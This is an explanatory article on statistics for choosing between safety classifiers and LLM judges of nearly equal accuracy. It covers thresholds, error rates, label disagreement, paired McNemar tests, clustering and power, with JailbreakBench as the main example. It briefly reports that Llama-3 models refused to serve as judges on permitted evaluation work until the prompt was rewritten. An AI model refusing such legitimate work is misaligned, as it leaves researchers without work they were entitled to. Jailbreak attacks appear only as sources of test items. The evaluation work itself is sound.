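# Choosing between safety classifiers or graders of nearly equal accuracy

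## What safety classifiers and graders do, and how one is chosen

A safety classifier is a model that labels text as safe or unsafe. Companies use the labels to block harmful requests to an AI system and harmful answers from it. A grader, also called a judge or autograder, scores the output of another model. It is usually a language model that follows a rubric, and it is used when there is too much output for people to read. A grader that only decides whether answers are harmful is acting as a safety classifier. Teams can usually choose from several classifiers or graders, and the best ones often have almost the same accuracy on a labelled test set.

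OpenAI's moderation model is a typical safety classifier. Developers send it text or images and get back an overall flag, plus a flag and a score for each category of harm, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). In its guide *Moderation*, OpenAI recommends using the overall flag for a first decision and the category flags and scores for logging, routing or human review.

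MLCommons, a consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, built a grader for its 2026 test of jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to get past a model's safeguards (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*). The grader first checks whether the answer is a refusal, then decodes any cipher or unusual format, and then gives two scores from 0 to 2. "Legitimization" measures whether the answer treats the hazardous act as acceptable, and "enablement" measures whether it would help someone carry out the act. For most kinds of harm, a 2 on either score makes the answer a violation. An answer that condemns a crime but explains in usable detail how to commit it scores 0 on legitimization and 2 on enablement, so it counts as a violation.

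### From a score to a decision

The MLCommons grader reaches its verdict by a fixed rule. Many safety classifiers instead produce a continuous score, and someone has to choose a threshold for it. Llama Guard, Meta's family of openly released classifiers, generates "safe" or "unsafe" as text. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* page explains that the probability of the first token (the first unit of text the model generates) serves as the "unsafe" score, to which users can apply a threshold. With a threshold t, the classifier flags item x whenever its score s(x) is at least t.

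The usual cuts are conventions. For Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench*, a safety dataset, researchers cut the judges' probabilities at 0.5 and their ratings on a 1–10 scale at 5.5. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, set out what such a cut assumes. Their classifier estimates how probable the text would be if it were unsafe and how probable if it were safe, and takes the difference of the two logarithms:

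s(x) = log p(x | unsafe) − log p(x | safe)

The classifier flags every item that scores above zero, which is the right threshold if safe and unsafe items are equally common and the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. If only one item in a hundred is unsafe, the right threshold under Bayes' rule rises to log 99, or about 4.6, because the evidence in the text must outweigh the 99-to-1 odds that an item is safe.

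Lowering a threshold catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones. This tradeoff is hardest near the edge of a policy, where harmful and harmless items use the same vocabulary. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Astroware AI's technical report on its own safety classifiers, notes that a prompt about weapons or malware may come from an attacker, a journalist or a security team. Two classifiers can therefore have similar accuracy but make quite different mistakes.

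The two-by-two table below separates the two kinds of mistake made by a judge built on Meta's language model Llama-3-70B. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) tested the judge on 300 prompt-response pairs. The counts are reconstructed from published percentages.

| | Reference label: harmful | Reference label: benign |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judge flags the item | 104 | 22 |
| Judge passes the item | 6 | 168 |
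| Total | 110 | 190 |

Accuracy is the share of items on which the judge gives the reference label, here 272 of 300 (104 plus 168), or 90.7 percent. When the labels come from human annotators, researchers often call this figure agreement. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the judge flags, here 22 of 190, or 11.6 percent. The false negative rate is the share of harmful items that it misses, here 6 of 110, or 5.5 percent. The base rate is the share of harmful items in the set, here 110 of 300, or 36.7 percent.

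The denominators are easy to confuse. A false positive rate of 11.6 percent does not mean that 11.6 percent of the flags are wrong; in this table 22 of the 126 flags are, which is 17.5 percent. Accuracy, for its part, depends on the base rate as well as on the judge:

accuracy = 1 − (base rate × false negative rate) − ((1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

A judge that passed everything would score 63.3 percent on these 300 items and 99 percent on traffic where one item in a hundred is harmful. The Llama-3-70B judge would score about 88.5 percent on that traffic if its two error rates stayed the same, but it would be far more useful than a judge that passed everything.

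### Where the reference labels come from

Every figure in that table is calculated as if the reference labels were correct. People usually assign these labels, and even qualified people with a written standard disagree about harm.

For the MLCommons grader, Maple and colleagues collected 859 human-labelled responses, and nine reviewers independently labelled 40 of them. The reliability of their final verdicts was 0.88, but it was only 0.54 for legitimization and 0.63 for enablement, the two scores that determine the verdict. Reviewers can give different scores and still reach the same verdict, because different pairs of scores may lead to it. A single reviewer then labelled the remaining responses, so disagreement between reviewers can't be measured for most of the set.

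Measured against those labels, the grader passed 16.4 percent of the violating responses and flagged 37.9 percent of the acceptable ones. Maple and colleagues report that this was the best balance among the candidates they tested, and that they had tuned the grader to keep misses low. They attribute much of the error to the difficulty of judging answers to jailbreaks, and note that disagreement among humans limits the agreement any grader can reach. Astroware AI also found problems with labels when it reviewed the remaining failures of its classifiers for *HaloGuard 1.0*, concluding that most of the apparent misses were mislabelled benchmark items. As the vendor, the company has an interest in that conclusion, but label errors are common enough that a team comparing close candidates should read the disputed items before trusting the ranking.

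### The two-step rule

Nearly equal scores are not unusual. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* lists three models with F1 scores of 82.9, 82.9 and 82.8 percent on the company's own moderation test set. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful items caught. On a second test set, ToxicChat, the same models score 79.3, 79.9 and 81.3 percent, so the model that ranked last on the first set ranks highest.

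A common way of handling such a field has two steps. The team sets a tolerance, meaning how far below the best measured accuracy a candidate may fall and still be considered, and keeps every candidate inside it:

keep candidate i if accuracy(i) ≥ best accuracy − tolerance

The remaining candidates form the near-tied set. The team chooses among them by a secondary criterion, another property that matters for the job, such as calibration (whether about 80 percent of the items scored 0.8 unsafe are in fact unsafe) or a realistic spread of scores. Accuracy determines only which candidates enter the set. A well-calibrated classifier with poor accuracy is therefore excluded, and within the set, an accuracy lead of a few tenths of a point cannot outweigh a large advantage on the secondary criterion.

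The secondary criterion depends on what the judge is for. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed language models for finance, considered two judges, DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5, which agreed on 91.6 percent of 3,000 responses. One of the researchers labelled all 252 disagreements and 252 of the agreements without seeing either verdict. With the two groups weighted by their frequency, DeepSeek matched the human label on 91.4 percent of responses and Claude on 90.0 percent. DeepSeek tended to be stricter than the human, and Claude more lenient. The researchers chose DeepSeek, partly for its slightly higher agreement and partly because a strict judge would not inflate their results. Although the two judges' agreement with the human differed by only 1.4 points, rescoring everything with Claude raised absolute scores by four to fifteen points. Every significant comparison kept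 its direction.

Other teams rank different properties second to accuracy, or above it. *MPIB* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on medical AI systems, selected its judge on 150 expert-checked items and held out another 150. It required machine-readable output on more than 99 percent of samples, gave priority to catching severe harm, and checked that the ranking of judges was the same on the held-out items. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026), a small classifier matched the accuracy of a much larger one that writes out its reasoning before each verdict, and it used less compute because it needed only a single pass over the text.

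### The JailbreakBench selection of 2024

JailbreakBench is a public benchmark and leaderboard for jailbreak attacks and defences against them. Its main measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a harmful answer, and a judge decides which answers are harmful. A lenient judge and a strict one would give the same attack different success rates, so Chao and colleagues tested six candidates before choosing one.

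The simplest candidate was a rule that matched strings of text. Two were general language models with a judging prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3-70B. The other three were specialised classifiers: the first two versions of Llama Guard and the judge from HarmBench, an earlier benchmark. The researchers were testing the prompts as well as the models. Llama-3-70B often refused to act as a judge under the prompt that worked for GPT-4, so they wrote another. The smaller Llama-3-8B often refused even with the new prompt, so they used the larger model instead.

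The researchers generated 200 jailbreak prompts for the test with three attack methods and collected the responses. Half the prompts came from PAIR, in which one language model refines prompts against another. Three experts labelled each pair of prompt and response, agreeing about 95 percent of the time and settling the rest by majority. The researchers then added 100 harmless examples that the experts did not label. These came from XS-Test, a collection of prompts that resemble dangerous ones, and were meant to catch judges that react to alarming words.

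| Judge | Agreement | Missed, of 110 harmful | False alarms, of 190 benign | Total errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 6 | 22 | 28 |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10 | 19 | 29 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 12 | 25 | 37 |
| HarmBench | 78.3% | 14 | 51 | 65 |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 67 | 17 | 84 |
| Rule-based | 56.0% | 10 | 122 | 132 |

The agreement figures are published, and the counts are reconstructed from the published percentages. A split of 110 harmful and 190 benign items reproduces 17 of the 18 published rates to one decimal place. The exception is Llama Guard's false positive rate, which is 8.9 percent under this split instead of 9.0. The split also implies that the experts judged about 90 of the 200 jailbreak attempts to have failed, since only 100 of the 190 benign items are from XS-Test.

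Llama-3-70B made one fewer error than GPT-4, too small a difference to show that either is the better judge. Their order also depends on the share of harmful items in the test set. GPT-4 raised three fewer false alarms but missed four more harmful answers, so with the same error rates it would have ranked higher on a set where less than about 30 percent of the items were harmful.

Chao and colleagues chose Llama-3-70B as their judge because its weights are open and its behaviour is reproducible. Anyone can download the model and run the same judge years later. GPT-4 was available only through OpenAI, which could change it, and it gave varying answers even with a fixed random seed. Some variation remained even with open weights, since running some models through a hosting service instead of locally shifted attack success rates by up to one to three points.

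The choice fits the two-step rule with a tolerance of one point, which leaves two candidates, only one of which has open weights. With a tolerance of three points, Llama Guard 2 would also have qualified, as it made exactly nine more errors than the leader. Its weights are open too, so the choice could no longer have been settled by openness alone.

An earlier version of the same paper shows what happens when the secondary criterion has no such limit. The researchers tested a different list of six candidates on 100 labelled items. GPT-4 had the highest agreement, at 88 percent, but they wanted an open judge that raised few false alarms, so they chose the first Llama Guard, at 76 percent. It flagged only 7 percent of the harmless items but missed 47 percent of the jailbreaks. They accepted that this might lower the measured success of every attack. On the later set of 300 items, the same classifier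 missed 67 of 110 jailbreaks. Its 12-point gap behind GPT-4 was larger than any reasonable tolerance, so the rule would have left them with GPT-4 or a search for better open candidates. By the final version, Llama-3-70B had been released, and they could use an open judge without losing any measured agreement.

Newer models have since superseded all the leading candidates. Llama Guard, for example, has reached its fourth version, which NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* page describes as a classifier of both text and images. The 2024 selection is still useful as an unusually clear record of a near-tied choice. Both error rates were published for every candidate, and the expert labels and judges' results are public, so anyone can redo the comparison.

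## When a difference in accuracy is only noise

Llama-3-70B made 28 errors on the 300 items in the JailbreakBench test set, GPT-4 made 29 and Llama Guard 2 made 37. On a different 300 items from the same sources, the counts would have been different, and perhaps the ranking too. A team choosing on accuracy needs to know how much the counts would vary between such sets. The usual measure of this is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a measured quantity.

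### The standard error of one accuracy

Accuracy is the average of the item scores, each 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the test items as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. The standard error then measures how much accuracy on the test typically differs from accuracy on the whole population.

If the true accuracy is p, a single score has variance p(1 − p). Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n, and taking the square root turns it back into a quantity on the same scale as accuracy:

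SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

At 90 percent accuracy on 300 items, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300) = 0.0173, or 1.7 points. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured accuracy will contain the true accuracy in about 95 percent of random samples of test items. The interval runs from 87.4 to 94.0 percent for Llama-3-70B and from 83.9 to 91.4 percent for Llama Guard 2.

The formula is textbook statistics. Miller, who works at Anthropic, set it out for language model evaluations because developers usually published their scores without error bars. It accounts only for chance in which test items were sampled, so accuracy can fall far outside the interval if attackers switch to a method that the test items don't include.

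### Two graders on the same items

The simplest way to compare two graders is to combine their standard errors:

SE of the difference, unpaired = √( SE_A² + SE_B² )

The measured accuracy gap between Llama-3-70B and GPT-4 is 0.3 points, with a standard error of 2.4 points. The gap between Llama-3-70B and Llama Guard 2 is 3.0 points, with a standard error of 2.5 points. Both gaps are smaller than two standard errors.

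This formula is right when the two graders have seen different items. When they have seen the same ones, it overstates the noise. Some items are hard for almost every grader, and a draw with many hard items lowers both scores together without changing the gap much. A paired comparison removes this shared luck by looking at the two graders item by item:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | no effect on the gap | b items |
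| A wrong | c items | no effect on the gap |

Only discordant items, which exactly one grader gets right, provide information about which grader is better. Items that both get right add one to each grader's number of correct answers, and items that both get wrong add nothing to either. If there are n items in total, including b that only the first grader gets right and c that only the second gets right, the gap in accuracy is (b − c)/n.

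Its standard error follows from the same table. The difference between the two scores is +1 on b items, −1 on c items and 0 on the rest. The average of the squared differences is therefore (b + c)/n, and subtracting the square of the average difference gives the variance for one item. Dividing by n and taking the root gives:

SE of the difference, paired = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

When the gap is small, the second term is negligible, so the standard error is close to √(b + c)/n. Miller writes the standard error in terms of the correlation between the two graders' scores. If the scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference.

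The error rates published for JailbreakBench only set limits on the number of discordant items, which one grader got right and the other got wrong. GPT-4 had four more misses and three fewer false alarms than the other grader, so the two differed on at least seven items. They differed on at most 57, which would be the case if they never made the same mistake. The paired standard error is therefore between 0.9 and 2.5 percentage points.

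A likelier value comes from Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, who compared more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks. On most benchmarks the paired standard error of a difference was close to the ordinary standard error of a single model's accuracy:

SE of the difference, paired ≈ √( p(1 − p) / n )

If the rule holds for safety judges, Llama-3-70B and GPT-4 differ on roughly 25 to 30 of the 300 items. This is an extrapolation, because all of Wang's data come from tests with correct answers, such as programming and mathematics. Still, about 10 percent discordant items seems a reasonable working assumption for two judges of this accuracy.

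### The exact McNemar test

If two graders are equally accurate, each discordant item is as likely to favour one as the other. The number that favour grader A then behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. The exact McNemar test calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one. With b as the larger count:

p = 2 × P( at least b heads in b + c tosses )

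The factor of two accounts for an equally uneven split in the other direction, and p is capped at 1. By convention, a difference is called statistically significant if p is below 0.05. Wang shows that this test (under the name "sign test") gives essentially the same answer as the paired standard error and the bootstrap, which redraws the test items at random many times.

For Llama-3-70B and GPT-4, the p-value is exactly 1 however many discordant items there are. The two judges' scores differ by one item, so b = c + 1, which is the most even split possible for an odd number of discordant items. The test therefore gives no evidence that either judge is more accurate.

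Llama Guard 2 is a less obvious case, because whether its nine extra errors are more than noise depends on how many mistakes the two judges shared.

| Discordant items | Only Llama-3-70B right | Only Llama Guard 2 right | Exact p-value |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 9 | 9 | 0 | 0.004 |
| 17 | 13 | 4 | 0.049 |
| 19 | 14 | 5 | 0.064 |
| 25 | 17 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 31 | 20 | 11 | 0.15 |
| 65 | 37 | 28 | 0.32 |

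The gap is significant only if the judges differ on 17 items or fewer, which would require Llama Guard 2 to have made at least 24 of Llama-3-70B's 28 mistakes. Wang's rule gives an estimate of 25 to 32 differing items for this pair, and so a p-value between about 0.1 and 0.15. A three-point lead on 300 items probably isn't enough to rule out chance.

The public results from Chao and colleagues would give the exact number. A team running its own selection should save each judge's verdict on each item, because two accuracy figures alone aren't enough for a paired test.

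### No difference found is not the same as no difference

A p-value of 1 means that these 300 items give no evidence that either Llama-3-70B or GPT-4 is better, but one of them still could be. A test on ten items would hardly ever find a significant difference, even between a good judge and a poor one.

To support a claim that two graders are interchangeable, a team has to reverse the burden of proof. It first chooses a margin, the largest gap it would be willing to ignore. It then tries to reject the possibility that the true gap is larger than that. With a margin of two points, this takes two one-sided tests:

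- Can the data rule out that Llama-3-70B is better by two points or more?
- Can the data rule out that it is worse by two points or more?

The graders count as equivalent within the margin only if both tests pass at the 5 percent level. Running two tests doesn't raise the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence above 5 percent, because the true gap can't be beyond both ends of the margin at once.

Suppose the two judges differ on 31 items, about 10 percent of the set, with 16 in favour of Llama-3-70B and 15 in favour of GPT-4. The paired standard error is 1.86 points. The measured gap of 0.33 points is 0.90 standard errors below the upper limit of +2 and 1.26 above the lower limit of −2. Passing each test requires a distance of at least 1.645 standard errors, so both tests fail.

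A 90 percent interval gives the same result. It leaves 5 percent on each side, so it lies wholly inside the margin exactly when both tests succeed. Here it runs from −2.7 to +3.4 points, so the data are compatible with Llama-3-70B being more than three points better than GPT-4 or more than two points worse. Showing equivalence within two points would require nine or fewer discordant items, and the fewest possible with these error rates is seven.

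Some researchers report the interval as a bound. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) measured whether extra training had changed how models behave. When a comparison showed no change, Kaplan reported the smallest range around zero that contained the 90 percent interval, to show how large a change might have gone unnoticed. For the two judges that bound is ±3.4 points, which is more informative than "no significant difference". Kaplan also notes that the study's reference margins, such as ±5 points, were not fixed before the measurements. A team that picks its margin after seeing the interval can call almost any pair of graders equivalent.

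*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recommends a Bayesian counterpart for comparing automatic graders with human ones. The analyst defines a region of practical equivalence around zero difference and checks whether the whole credible interval, the range of plausible values given the data, falls inside it. A common default is ±0.18 on the log-odds scale, or about ±1.6 percentage points for accuracies near 90 percent. This default comes from general statistical practice, so a safety team would have to decide whether a gap of that size matters for its use.

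With enough data, a difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter. If the same 0.33-point gap appeared on 100,000 items with 10 percent discordant, it would be more than three standard errors from zero, and its 90 percent interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.5 points. One grader would almost certainly be more accurate, but few teams would care about a difference that small.

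### Noise in the grader's own answers

A language model can give different verdicts on the same item when someone runs it twice. Miller and Wang therefore divide the variance of a score into two parts:

total variance = variance between items + average variance within an item

The variance between items arises because some items are harder than others, and a new sample would contain a different mix. Only using more items can reduce its effect. The variance within an item, which Wang calls prediction noise, comes from randomness in the model's answers. Running the model K times on every item and averaging the scores divides this variance by K.

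How much it helps to run each question more than once depends on how random the answers are. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Two runs per question cut the total variance by a third, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs cuts it by more than two thirds.

Wang measured the gain on real benchmarks. HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, is a typical small test. For models that solve about half the problems, these are the gaps needed to reach a p-value of 0.05:

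| Method | Gap needed |
|---|---:|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 2–4 points |

Pairing and averaging work so well together because the first removes much of the variation between problems and the second removes the randomness in the answers. On most of Wang's benchmarks, that randomness was the larger part of the variation left after pairing.

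Graders are unlikely to gain as much from averaging repeated runs, because they usually choose between a few labels and many choose consistently. Kaplan had Llama-3.3-70B label 600 replies twice, and it repeated its label 98.5 percent of the time. If two graders are each that consistent and differ on 10 percent of items, randomness in their answers makes up about 15 percent of the variance of the gap in accuracy. Averaging many runs would then shrink the standard error by about 8 percent. Averaging doesn't help a classifier that always returns the same score for the same text.

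Even so, a change in 1.5 percent of labels is four or five items out of 300, enough to reverse a lead of one error. Kaplan's study checks for this kind of noise with a null test, which samples the same model twice and compares the two samples as if they came from different models. The true difference is zero, so the measured differences show how much noise to expect. For one set of questions, 2 of 40 such comparisons gave a 95 percent interval that excluded zero, which is the rate chance predicts. A team can do the same with a grader by running it twice over the test set and counting how many verdicts change.

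Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. In the example with evenly spread chances of a correct answer, a model at temperature zero gets each question either always right or always wrong. This removes the randomness within questions but triples the variance between them, so the total variance for a single run stays the same. Wang observed this pattern on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the noise came from the answers at a temperature of 0.8 and from the choice of questions at 0.2, while the total hardly changed. If a grader will run at temperature zero in practice, the team should still test it that way.

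Averaging also changes what the comparison measures. Wang gives the example of two models, one with a 60 percent chance of answering each true-or-false question correctly and the other with a 61 percent chance. With enough runs the difference becomes statistically significant, but if the user takes a majority vote over many answers, both models score 100 percent. A team should therefore test graders the way it will use them, whether that is one call per item or a vote among several.

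### Wrong labels

None of these formulas allows for errors in the reference labels. Random errors make graders look slightly more alike than they are. If a random fraction e of the labels on a safe-or-unsafe test are wrong, a grader with true accuracy p has an expected measured accuracy of e + p(1 − 2e), so the gap between two graders is multiplied by 1 − 2e. With 5 percent of the labels wrong, a true gap of 3 points appears as 2.7 points on average.

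Individual labels matter much more when two graders are nearly tied. Correcting a wrong label changes both scores equally if the graders gave the same verdict, but if they gave opposite verdicts, it adds an error to one and removes an error from the other, so the gap changes by two errors. Correcting one wrong label among the items that only Llama-3-70B got right would put GPT-4 ahead. For JailbreakBench, the experts' 95 percent agreement leaves around ten of their 200 items in dispute.

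For *GuidedBench* (2025), a benchmark of jailbreak methods, two experts independently labelled 700 responses and agreed on 93.4 percent of them. Three language models serving as judges scored quite differently depending on which expert supplied the labels:

| Judge | Agreement with expert A | Agreement with expert B |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 97.1% | 94.9% |
| Doubao | 92.8% | 89.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 88.5% |

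Switching to the other expert's labels lowered every judge's accuracy by two to four points, but the ranking stayed the same. DeepSeek-v3's lead of more than four points holds with either set of labels. The gap between Doubao and GPT-4o was 0.3 points with one expert and 0.9 with the other, both small compared with the disagreement between the experts.

Adding more test items won't fix labels that are consistently wrong in one direction. If the annotators label every mention of a weapon as harmful, a grader that does the same will gain an advantage that becomes more statistically significant as the test set grows. The remedy is to have people reread the items on which the graders disagree, without telling them which grader gave which verdict. There are usually few such items. If two graders disagree on a tenth of 300 items, there are 30 to reread.

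### Items that are not independent

The standard error formulas assume that items are independent. In safety test sets they often aren't, because it is easy to write many items from one idea. The 900 items in CASE-Bench come in pairs made from 450 queries, according to Stanford AIMS Lab. Two of its judges score 83.6 and 83.0 percent, but the standard error of either figure would be about 1.2 points even if all 900 items were independent.

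The JailbreakBench items are related too. Fifty of the 200 attack prompts use a single handwritten template with different strings of characters added, and another 50 come from one automated method. If a judge misclassifies the style of response that the template produces, it may make the same mistake many times.

Miller's solution is to group related items into clusters and calculate a clustered standard error. For a paired comparison, one first takes the difference between the graders' scores on each item and subtracts the average difference. Then:

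SE, clustered = √( sum over clusters of (total within the cluster)² ) / n

A clustered standard error adds up the differences within each cluster before squaring them, so differences in the same direction make it larger. For example, one grader might get nine items wrong that another gets right, out of 300, with no items the other way around. If the nine items are unrelated, they add about 9 to the sum of squares, and the standard error is about 1 point. If all nine are variants of one prompt, they add about 81, and the standard error is about 3 points. The three-point gap is then only about one standard error instead of three, which is weak evidence that the graders differ.

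Miller recalculated the standard errors of Anthropic models' scores on three public tests to account for related questions. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which translates the same math problems into several languages, it was nearly twice the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10 percent larger.

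The method needs a reasonable number of clusters. It would work for the 450 queries of CASE-Bench, but not for JailbreakBench if the clusters were its three attack methods, because three totals are too few to estimate well how much totals vary. In that case it is better to report the gap separately for each attack and check whether it always has the same sign. Wang's measurements don't correct for clusters, so the rule of thumb for paired noise underestimates the noise in sets with many related items.

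### Comparing a whole field

Choosing a model usually means comparing more than two candidates, and each extra comparison is another chance for noise to look like a real difference. Nine equally good models form 36 pairs. If each pair is tested at the 5 percent level, about two will appear significant by chance.

In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed a ranking from Meta's report on its Llama 3 models. It gave nine models' accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with 14,042 questions. The software library, also called evalci, takes a table of results for each item and returns confidence intervals and significance tests. These include the exact McNemar test, which it uses when there are fewer than 25 discordant items, meaning items that only one of the two models being compared got right.

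Chandrahas tested all 36 pairs and applied Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 36, the next smallest by 35 and so on, then raises any corrected value that is lower than the one before it to match. After the correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. These gaps were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, and each had a corrected p-value of 0.065.

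Each of those three gaps is a little over two standard errors, so each would have counted as significant without the correction for multiple comparisons. The analysis had to be unpaired because the models' answers to individual questions were not public. A paired test would probably have been more sensitive, so Chandrahas describes three as an upper limit.

Safety teams face the same problem with far fewer items. The six JailbreakBench candidates form 15 pairs. Even if Llama-3-70B and Llama Guard 2 differed on only 17 items, Holm's correction would at least double the p-value of 0.049, and the difference would no longer be significant.

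### Telling bias from noise

Two graders can disagree with human raters equally often for different reasons. One may be slightly too strict on everything, while the other is erratic. Accuracy and the usual measures of agreement don't distinguish between these faults, although consistent strictness is much easier to correct.

Dubois and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, developed a statistical model to separate them. It is a form of regression in which each score depends on a sum of effects:

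underlying score = overall average + grader + model being graded + item + (grader × item)

The grader effect captures how strict or lenient a grader is overall. The item effect captures responses that everyone scores high or low. The last term captures disagreements on particular items, such as when a grader is harsh only on medical questions. Whatever the sum can't explain is noise. Because the model is Bayesian, it gives a range of plausible values for each effect, which is useful when there are few human labels. *LLM judges on trial*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the work, explains that the approach suits pass-or-fail verdicts and counts as well as ratings from 1 to 10.

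In one of the paper's examples, human and automatic graders rate the same responses from 1 to 10. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, is below zero, mostly because the graders use the scale differently. The regression shows that the humans consistently give higher scores and that the disagreements on particular items are small. When the researchers remove the grader effects and simulate the scores again, agreement rises substantially.

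All the examples use simulated data, so they show that the method can separate bias from noise, but not how much of the disagreement among real graders is bias. The method also needs suitable data. The example that estimates disagreements on individual items uses 50 responses to each of four questions.

If a grader loses two points of accuracy because it is uniformly too strict, a different threshold or a clearer rubric may recover them. A team comparing close candidates should make that change on separate data before the final test. If the grader's errors are scattered, there is no such adjustment to make, and its measured accuracy is a fairer guide to what it can do.

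## What small test sets do to the choice

The choices described so far were based on small labelled sets. JailbreakBench has 300 items, MLCommons labelled 859 responses, and the medical benchmark MPIB selected its judge on 150. Comparisons on sets this small miss most of the accuracy gaps a team would care about, and the top score is usually higher than the true accuracy of the classifier or grader that earned it.

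### Why there are so few items

Labelling harm takes people who know the subject, and careful teams have several of them read each item. Three experts each labelled the 200 jailbreak attempts in JailbreakBench, for a total of 600 judgements. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) cites CUAD, a dataset of 510 contracts that law students and attorneys labelled at an estimated cost of $2 million, or nearly $4,000 per contract.

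*GuidedBench* had 32,491 responses, but its two experts labelled only 700 of them. The researchers chose that number to measure a percentage to within 5 points at 99 percent confidence. That precision is reasonable for measuring one judge's agreement with the experts, but two of the judges were less than one point apart, well within that margin.

*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) chose between GPT-4 and a keyword judge using 100 labelled pairs. The published error rates imply that about 38 of the pairs were harmful and that GPT-4 missed five of them. GPT-4's false negative rate was therefore 13.2 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 6 to 27 percent. The keyword judge also missed five, so GPT-4's higher agreement with the labels, 92 percent against 62 percent, came entirely from fewer false alarms.

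Harmful requests are often a small fraction of the full set. If one request in a hundred is harmful, a random sample of 300 contains about three harmful requests, and finding 110 would mean labelling about 11,000. Teams therefore add harmful examples, as Chao and colleagues did by generating jailbreaks.

Their false negative rates still rest on only 110 harmful items. Llama-3-70B missed 6 (5.5 percent) and GPT-4 missed 10 (9.1 percent), a difference that is not significant however much their misses overlap. The exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.13 if GPT-4 missed everything that Llama-3-70B missed, and 0.45 if they had no misses in common.

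### How many items a comparison needs

The power of a test is its chance of finding a significant difference when there is a true gap of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number of items that a paired comparison needs. With g for the true gap in accuracy and d for the share of discordant items, both as proportions, it is:

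n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − g²) / g²

The formula follows from the paired standard error, √((d − g²)/n). A measured gap is significant at the 5 percent level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Measured gaps vary around the true gap, and 80 percent of them are higher than the true gap minus 0.84 standard errors. For 80 percent of measured gaps to be significant, the true gap must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, and solving for n gives the formula.

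| True gap | 5% discordant | 10% discordant | 20% discordant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 point | 3,920 | 7,840 | 15,690 |
| 2 points | 970 | 1,950 | 3,920 |
| 3 points | 430 | 860 | 1,740 |
| 5 points | 150 | 310 | 620 |

If two graders disagree on 10 percent of items, the JailbreakBench set of 300 is large enough to detect a gap of about 5 points. The chance of detecting a 3-point gap is roughly 38 percent, and for a 2-point gap it is 20 percent. When a small gap is detected, the measured gap is larger than the true one. With 30 disagreements, the result of an exact test is significant only if the split is at least 21 to 9, which is a measured gap of 4 points. A grader that is truly 2 points better can therefore reach significance only if its measured lead is, by chance, at least twice its true lead.

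A team with a fixed test set can rearrange the formula to find the smallest gap it can reliably detect, which is about 2.8 × √(d/n). *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of long-video question-answering methods, applies this to a comparison with 35 discordant items out of 200. Those items split 18 to 17, but the comparison could reliably detect only gaps of 8.3 points or more, so the near-even split does not establish a tie.

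The formula relies on a normal approximation, which is least reliable when there are few discordant items. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, uses exact calculations instead. In those calculations, detecting a 75-to-25 split with 80 percent power takes about 30 discordant pairs. This matches the table, since 300 items with 10 percent discordant give 30 discordant pairs, and a 75-to-25 split of those pairs is an accuracy gap of 5 points. With only nine discordant pairs, the same power requires a split of about 91 to 9.

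Comparisons of false negative rates are often in this range. If two judges differ on 11 of 110 harmful items, the result is significant only if the split is 10 to 1 or wider, a difference of at least 8 points in the false negative rate. If the gap between 5.5 and 9.1 percent were real, detecting it would take about 590 harmful items, nearly twice as many as the whole JailbreakBench set. For groups of fewer than 25 pairs, the *Qistas* software reports an interval and runs no test.

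Large public benchmarks also have too few questions to reliably detect small gaps. Kotawala checked 40 comparisons between five open models on four tasks to see whether each task had enough questions to detect the observed gap. There were too few questions in all seven comparisons with gaps of 2 points or less, in four of the ten with larger gaps of up to 5 points, and in none of the 23 with gaps above 5 points. One comparison showed a gap of 0.46 points on 10,042 questions, about half the number needed for a gap that small. Its p-value was 0.049 under the approximate McNemar test and 0.054 under the exact one.

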